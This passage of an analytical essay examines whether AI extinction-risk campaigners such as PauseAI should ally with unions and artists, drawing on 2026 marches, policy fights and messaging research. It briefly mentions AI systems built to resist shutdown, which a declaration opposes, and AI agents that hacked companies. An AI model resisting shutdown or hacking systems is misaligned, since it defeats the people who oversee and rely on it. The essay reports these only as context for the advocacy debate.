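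Opposing federal preemption of state AI laws is probably the goal that best suits the alliance. Unions want states to be free to regulate workplaces, safety groups want them to be free to regulate frontier models, and neither has to endorse the other's bill. But blocking preemption only preserves the chance to pass state laws later, and the groups have to defeat each new attempt. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered one such attempt in June, which a safety group criticized for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

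The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. It also opposes AI systems designed to improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. A law with those terms would restrain frontier AI more than any other demand in the table. Hardin (2026) names the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the AFT and SAG-AFTRA among the supporters in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*.

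However, the signatories agreed only with the "spirit" of the declaration's 33 principles, and union supporters may have cared more about others, such as sharing AI's economic benefits. No principle says that developers must pay artists for training data. The AFT's other decisions suggest that its signature commits it to little. It has partnered with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI, and its president, Randi Weingarten, has said that the union doesn't support a national moratorium on data centers, according to *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

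**Limits on compute.** In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data center construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Sanders presented AI as a threat to jobs, privacy and "even our very survival as human beings". Of the demands with union support, the moratorium would most directly restrict an input to frontier AI, and it wouldn't require judges or regulators to decide which models are dangerous.

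The moratorium still has gaps. Companies could keep training in their existing data centers and build more abroad. OpenAI announced a gigawatt facility in the United Arab Emirates in 2025, according to Understanding AI. Algorithms would keep improving during the ban, which could create the overhang Barnett describes. The moratorium would also end once Congress passed the required legislation, which might concern wages and electricity bills and barely mention frontier models. In any case, one superforecaster put the bill's chance of passing at "less than zero".

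### Whether unions want restraint at all

Congress has since moved the other way. On December 1, 2026, the House voted 249 to 176 for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). The Senate had already passed it. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*, expects the act to speed up data center construction, because a lack of power is the main obstacle. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) says the bill would help data centers but is not an unqualified gift to the industry.

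Unions lobbied both for and against the bill. Building trades unions were mostly eager supporters, Heatmap News reported in October in *The Crucial Hardhat Union That Has Yet to Endorse the Permitting Bill* (2026). The opponents included unions of longshore workers, flight attendants, nurses and teachers, according to *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026), a post on a site that campaigned against the bill.

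In the letters Johnson reprints, even the opponents didn't ask Congress to slow AI. The longshore union objected to shorter environmental reviews and to data centers on public land. The flight attendants' president, Sara Nelson, criticized the AI lobby and said residents were losing their say over local projects. She wanted minimum standards for jobs and the environment, and negotiations that would let workers and communities "share in the benefits".

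The building trades have reason to disagree, because data centers give their members work. Mills Rodrigo reports that, excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending was nearly 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. In July, data centers accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction spending. Local 26 of the electricians' union, in Northern Virginia, has taken on hundreds of new apprentices to build data centers. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March, and construction unions have helped fight data center moratoriums in the states. In Park and Tegmark's terms, these unions are collaborationists, since they expect to gain if restraint fails.

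Unions now disagree publicly about data centers. An official of Local 26 wrote in *The New York Times* in August that people who want to keep using chatbots and streaming films should support data centers. Tyler Turner, the president of the office workers' union, replied in *The Guardian* that labor should unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible. Building trades unions and businesses have formed a coalition to promote what it calls "common-sense" rules for data centers, according to Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers*.

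Union leaders who dislike AI mostly want a say in how employers use it. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reports an event with Sanders where the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, called a race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous". Someone campaigning against extinction risk from AI could have said the same, but Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers wanted a "fair share" of the profits for workers, and has pressed for a 32-hour week. The Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, wants a safety driver in every robotaxi. Employers could meet all these demands while developers kept training stronger models every few months.

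Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that the head of the AFL-CIO probably couldn't give a clear answer about what AI policy should achieve. Many in the labor movement see AI as the latest form of automation or surveillance. Merchant said that Sanders's comments about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Some on the left think AI companies exaggerate how fast their technology is improving, so a warning that it could soon kill everyone can sound to them like more exaggeration.

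The most likely partners for extinction campaigners are therefore the unions that already support limits on compute. National Nurses United, the Association of Flight Attendants and the American Association of University Professors all back the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium, according to *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026). The nurses and flight attendants also opposed the permitting bill, so they held their position when Congress voted. They could reach that position without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

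## What happened when the groups campaigned together

For campaigners worried that AI could cause human extinction, marching with other groups is riskier than backing the same bill as a union, because bystanders and reporters hear every speaker and may conclude that the protest was about something else. PauseAI UK marched with other groups in London in February 2026. Nine months later, it held a bigger march without them.

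### The London march of 28 February 2026

PauseAI UK organized the march with Pull the Plug, a new campaign about the harms of existing AI products, and Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies (panels of ordinary people who hear from experts and recommend policies). Pull the Plug's founders were Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Neither PauseAI nor Transformer names a union among the organizers, so the march tested an alliance with creative workers and left-wing campaigners more than one with organized labor.

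Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said before the joint campaign that most people in AI safety like broad protests in theory but have misgivings about working with groups that don't emphasize extinction. He found Pull the Plug's organizers sincere, but he kept the two brands distinct and gave PauseAI its own signup page and demands. On that page, PauseAI called on the chief executives of AI companies to support a "pause in principle", meaning they would stop if every other developer also stopped and independent auditors verified it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would. Pull the Plug wanted legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI.

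The march began at OpenAI's office near King's Cross and passed the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, with speeches along the way. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store pricing, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, data and children, and they shouted "no" each time. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, told the marchers that their different concerns had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down".

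Transformer's reporter met three picture-book authors and illustrators. One had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A musician named Andy suggested licensing AI for legitimate uses only. Many people brought up data centers and water.

Transformer put the peak attendance at about 300, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including an assembly afterward. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) refers to "thousands", far above the other counts. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen people.

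It is unclear how many of the 300 came because of PauseAI. PauseAI UK later said the two main groups had turned out in equal numbers, while one attendee, going partly by signups, guessed that Pull the Plug supporters outnumbered PauseAI's three to one. Those estimates put PauseAI's turnout between 75 and 150.

### Complaints from both sides

Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes AI threatens humanity's existence, thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb". He described the mood as "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing", according to Understanding AI. Apart from the risk of extinction, he expects AI to be good for the world, so he did not want to condemn nuclear-powered data centers or chant "Stop the slop!" He happily joined in with "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" A chant telling chief executives and "techbros" to get back in the basement angered him most. PauseAI UK's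 members argued for days in their group chat about whether to say "techbro". Hazelden still liked PauseAI but said he probably wouldn't attend another protest it held with a group he disliked.

At the assembly afterward, people sat at small tables to discuss their fears and possible solutions. Three of the six people at Hazelden's table worried mainly about extinction, and the table's summary for the room put it first in a long list of concerns. Another table reported that everyone there could agree on only one thing, that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp. Extinction risk lost prominence by being listed with so many other concerns, without anyone needing to argue against it.

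Unlike another marcher, who wanted to hear more about extinction, the blogger sayyesdono thought the speeches had too much about it. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, sayyesdono complained of a lot of AI hype from the speakers and thought "doomer" rhetoric made "the worst possible popular front" because it was so far from how people encounter AI in daily life.

Extinction Rebellion's account of the day comes from a volunteer who is also a creative worker. A passerby asked about her biggest fears. She thought first of warfare and surveillance, but told him about data centers' use of energy and water, and then about nature, creativity and freedom. He was a lawyer worried about his job, and by her account neither of them mentioned extinction.

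PauseAI UK considers the march a great success in bringing together people worried about AI ethics and people worried about AI safety, two historically opposed groups. It has a good case on turnout and publicity, since *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Independent* and *MIT Technology Review* all covered the event. Miller's safeguards also worked within their limits. PauseAI (2026) led its press release with the pause demand and quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell on extinction. But separate branding did not let PauseAI control its partners' speeches or what their supporters told passersby.

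### Narrower protests in San Francisco and London

Three later protests had narrower coalitions:

| Protest in 2026 | Organizers | Main demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, March 21 | Stop the AI Race | AI companies commit to pause if the others do | About 200 |
| London, November 21 | PauseAI UK | A treaty pausing frontier AI | About 1,000 |
| London, December 5 | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion | Government controls on AI and data centers | Hundreds |

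Michaël Trazzi, who led the San Francisco protest, told Understanding AI that he "didn't try to have the largest anti-AI protest possible". He wanted a demand that AI companies' leaders and employees could support, and he particularly hoped to reach staff at Anthropic. The idea came from a hunger strike in September 2025, when he and Denys Sheremet sat outside Google DeepMind's office for two and a half weeks and demanded that Google stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to stop. Four months later a journalist asked Hassabis whether he would advocate such a pause, and he replied, "I think so."

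Some speakers in San Francisco talked about chatbots and teenage suicide, but most of the people Understanding AI's reporter met were there because they were worried about human extinction. Earlier AI safety protests in the United States had attracted about 25 people, so turnout rose eightfold without a broad coalition. Turnout in London grew by a similar factor, from a few dozen to 300.

Coverage can still be inaccurate when the message is narrow. Transformer described AI-generated coverage of the San Francisco protest that showed a dense crowd and a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner, whereas one of the real signs read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER".

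PauseAI UK called its November protest the March Against AI Extinction. About 1,000 people, most of them young, walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Venezuelan newspaper CiudadCCS. The name fits PauseAI UK's strategy of getting people to associate it with the dangers of human-level and superhuman AI. The group expects advances in AI to frighten more of the public into looking for such a group. Many of its members have never campaigned before, and it thinks a measured, nonpartisan tone suits them.

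Miller's group had estimated that attendance at its protests doubled roughly every seven months. Starting from 300 people in February, that rate implies about 700 by late November, so the march drew more people than the trend predicted, even with PauseAI UK as the sole organizer. The turnout also counts against Alex McCoy of Humans First's remark to Transformer that conversations about extinction among rich tech workers were "not the message" to bring hundreds of people to a protest.

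But the news had changed since February. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days in September. They had been reading about AI agents that hacked companies, and about Jacob Coxon's warning after he quit Anthropic. *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) covered a protest at Downing Street that month, after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. A joint march in November might have been larger still, and some of the 1,000 may have discovered PauseAI through February's joint march. A handful of protests in different months and cities can't show which framing works better.

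PauseAI UK's biggest influx so far, the September surge, followed warnings about extinction. This bears on the idea that job loss will be the "breaking event" that mobilizes the public.

*Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that two weeks after PauseAI UK's march, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion also walked from the BBC to Downing Street. They reused February's name, March Against the Machines. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* cited copyright theft, surveillance and environmental damage, and let people register for a trade union bloc, but didn't mention extinction. One placard slogan, "Stop AI before it stops us", would have suited either march. The partners may just have chosen different dates, but by the end of the year they were marching separately, each about its own concerns.

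### PauseAI's campaign about jobs

PauseAI itself has also tried to connect jobs and extinction. Its *AI is not just coming for your job* starts from AI companies' stated aim of building systems that outperform people at most paid work, then points out that AI already helps decide who gets a job, a loan or bail. PauseAI argues that the companies' larger goal is AI that surpasses humans at everything, including building more powerful AI, and that nobody knows how to keep such systems under control. Because leading scientists warn that this could end in extinction, PauseAI says developers should stop work on the most dangerous systems until they can prove to independent evaluators that those systems are safe.

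The campaign planned to collect workers' stories, form coalitions with unions and creative industries, and hold a global day of action. PauseAI says openly that it isn't trying "to save any one job".

The argument is weakest where it moves from job loss to loss of control. An AI could replace most illustrators without being able to escape human control, so a worker can accept that AI threatens jobs and reject the claim that it will escape control. A pause also wouldn't withdraw the models that already compete with illustrators. It would help people more if their jobs are safe from today's models but perhaps not from next year's.

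One person who spent about a year at PauseAI's global organization had hoped that people would join over other issues and come to care about extinction later, much as people who go vegan for the environment often start to care about animals. The organizers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but this person reports "literally zero uptake". Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. This person now thinks PauseAI should put extinction at the front of everything it does. That is one person's recollection, but few others have tried to recruit artists to the cause.

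PauseAI UK treats job automation and autonomous weapons as issues that can lead people to worry about extinction. But PauseAI US, a separate organization that Holly Elmore leads, has described itself on the EA Forum as a coalition of people who want a pause "for whatever reason they may have". It says its community includes artists worried about copyright and SAG-AFTRA members worried about digital replicas. On this view, the feud between people focused on AI ethics and those focused on extinction risk is "silly", because not building more powerful models would help with both concerns.

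An experiment in March 2026 supports starting with something other than extinction. The EA Forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomized trial by Social Change Lab, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. Extinction motivated them least, scoring 14 out of 100. The trial is better evidence than asking people to compare slogans, but it still measures only what people say they would do. A message that does badly with the average Briton can also still bring out 1,000 people in a city of about nine million.

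The trial doesn't show whether talking about jobs displaces concern about extinction. Researchers could test this by giving one group a message about jobs and another no message, then asking both about extinction right away and, preferably, again some weeks later. If the first group was more concerned than the second, that would support PauseAI UK's stepping stones argument, but if it was less concerned, Hazelden's discomfort would look justified.

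### Whether everyone means the same pause

When Miller announced the February march, one LessWrong commenter worried about "conflationary alliances", which hold together because their members understand a shared word differently. "Pause" was already such a word. PauseAI wants frontier development to stop until someone can show that it is safe. Extinction Rebellion's volunteer also wrote that the marchers wanted a pause, but she meant one long enough for people to "decide together what we are building". If a citizens' assembly voted to resume development before anyone had shown that it was safe, that would satisfy her condition but not PauseAI's.

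Another commenter thought the main problem was getting people to understand superintelligence. Audiences, and even some people at AI companies, tend to picture a better chatbot instead of something that could outmaneuver human opponents. This commenter thought radical policies would help, such as forbidding individuals to own more than eight GPUs (the chips that run AI) or negotiating an international pause with China. Politicians would adopt such policies only if they understood the danger fairly accurately, so the commenter considered talk about present harms mostly a distraction.

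The same commenter would have felt differently if there were already a good, politically feasible policy that only needed a bigger coalition. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether such a policy exists. Opposing federal preemption comes close to being one, but it only keeps later laws possible.

PauseAI US reasonably answers that people can support the same pause for different reasons. This argument works best while campaigners are trying to get a pause adopted. Once governments negotiate exemptions and the conditions for ending the pause, supporters who wanted job protection might accept a deal that leaves the extinction risk in place. Writing those terms would require a much better understanding of superintelligence than marching for a pause does.

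### Leicht's case against a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht predicts that to grow, a movement would need anger about jobs, inequality and the environment. Those issues are easier to campaign on than extinction, so they would gradually take over the movement.

The February speeches fit that prediction, but PauseAI UK afterward kept its demand and put extinction in the name of its next big march. Nine months is a short test, but PauseAI's name would make it awkward for the group to start campaigning for something else.

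Leicht also argues that movements can't easily change their demands, because members see a change as betrayal. Useful AI policy has to change as the technology does. If campaigners had united around a pause at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, their demand would now be unworkable. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, whereas nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. A "pause in principle" contains no technical threshold that could go out of date, but it specifies very little about what a pause would involve.

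Leicht's third worry is astroturfing, or passing off an organized campaign as spontaneous public feeling. In 2025, 99 senators voted against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and he believes they did so partly because the opposition looked genuine. Politicians care about a few thousand activists mainly as a sign of what other voters think, and activists whom donors have assembled are not much of a sign.

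Opponents have made this accusation. According to Transformer, Marc Andreessen dismissed efforts to communicate AI risks as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, made the same accusation about protests in San Francisco, Poland and Bellevue, Washington. But Leicht also predicted that lawmakers would believe the accusation, which matters more, and neither example shows that they do. Campaigners could make it less plausible by being open about who runs and funds them. After the February march, a LessWrong user complained that Pull the Plug's website didn't name any organizers.

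Leicht also fears that the public will judge all AI safety work by a movement's worst moments. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and the man police arrested had reportedly written about extinction risk and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted ways with John Sherman, little more than two weeks after hiring him, over clips in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. Neither incident came from unions or artists, so avoiding an alliance with them wouldn't have prevented it.

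Leicht instead proposes narrow groups that each speak for one constituency. His model is Encode, which combined youth advocacy with legislation against child sexual abuse material, and he suggests similar groups for labor, or for artists and copyright. This would be a loose alliance between separate groups, like Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. It would limit movement capture, but an artists' group could win everything it wanted on copyright without slowing frontier AI. If safety donors created the group, accusations of astroturfing would also do more damage, because the group would be hiding its purpose. The plan looks better for organizations that already have their own members and money.

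McCoy replies that without "capital-P politics" AI safety's concerns "will be left out" of legislation. Sherman thinks advocates have to "take side roads to get to the destination" and says that those who refuse are stuck. Leicht would answer that an indirect approach can lead to a different outcome from the one advocates wanted.

Elections have often put the prospective allies on opposite sides. Understanding AI reports that in a North Carolina primary in March 2026, Bernie Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political fund led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, ran for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.
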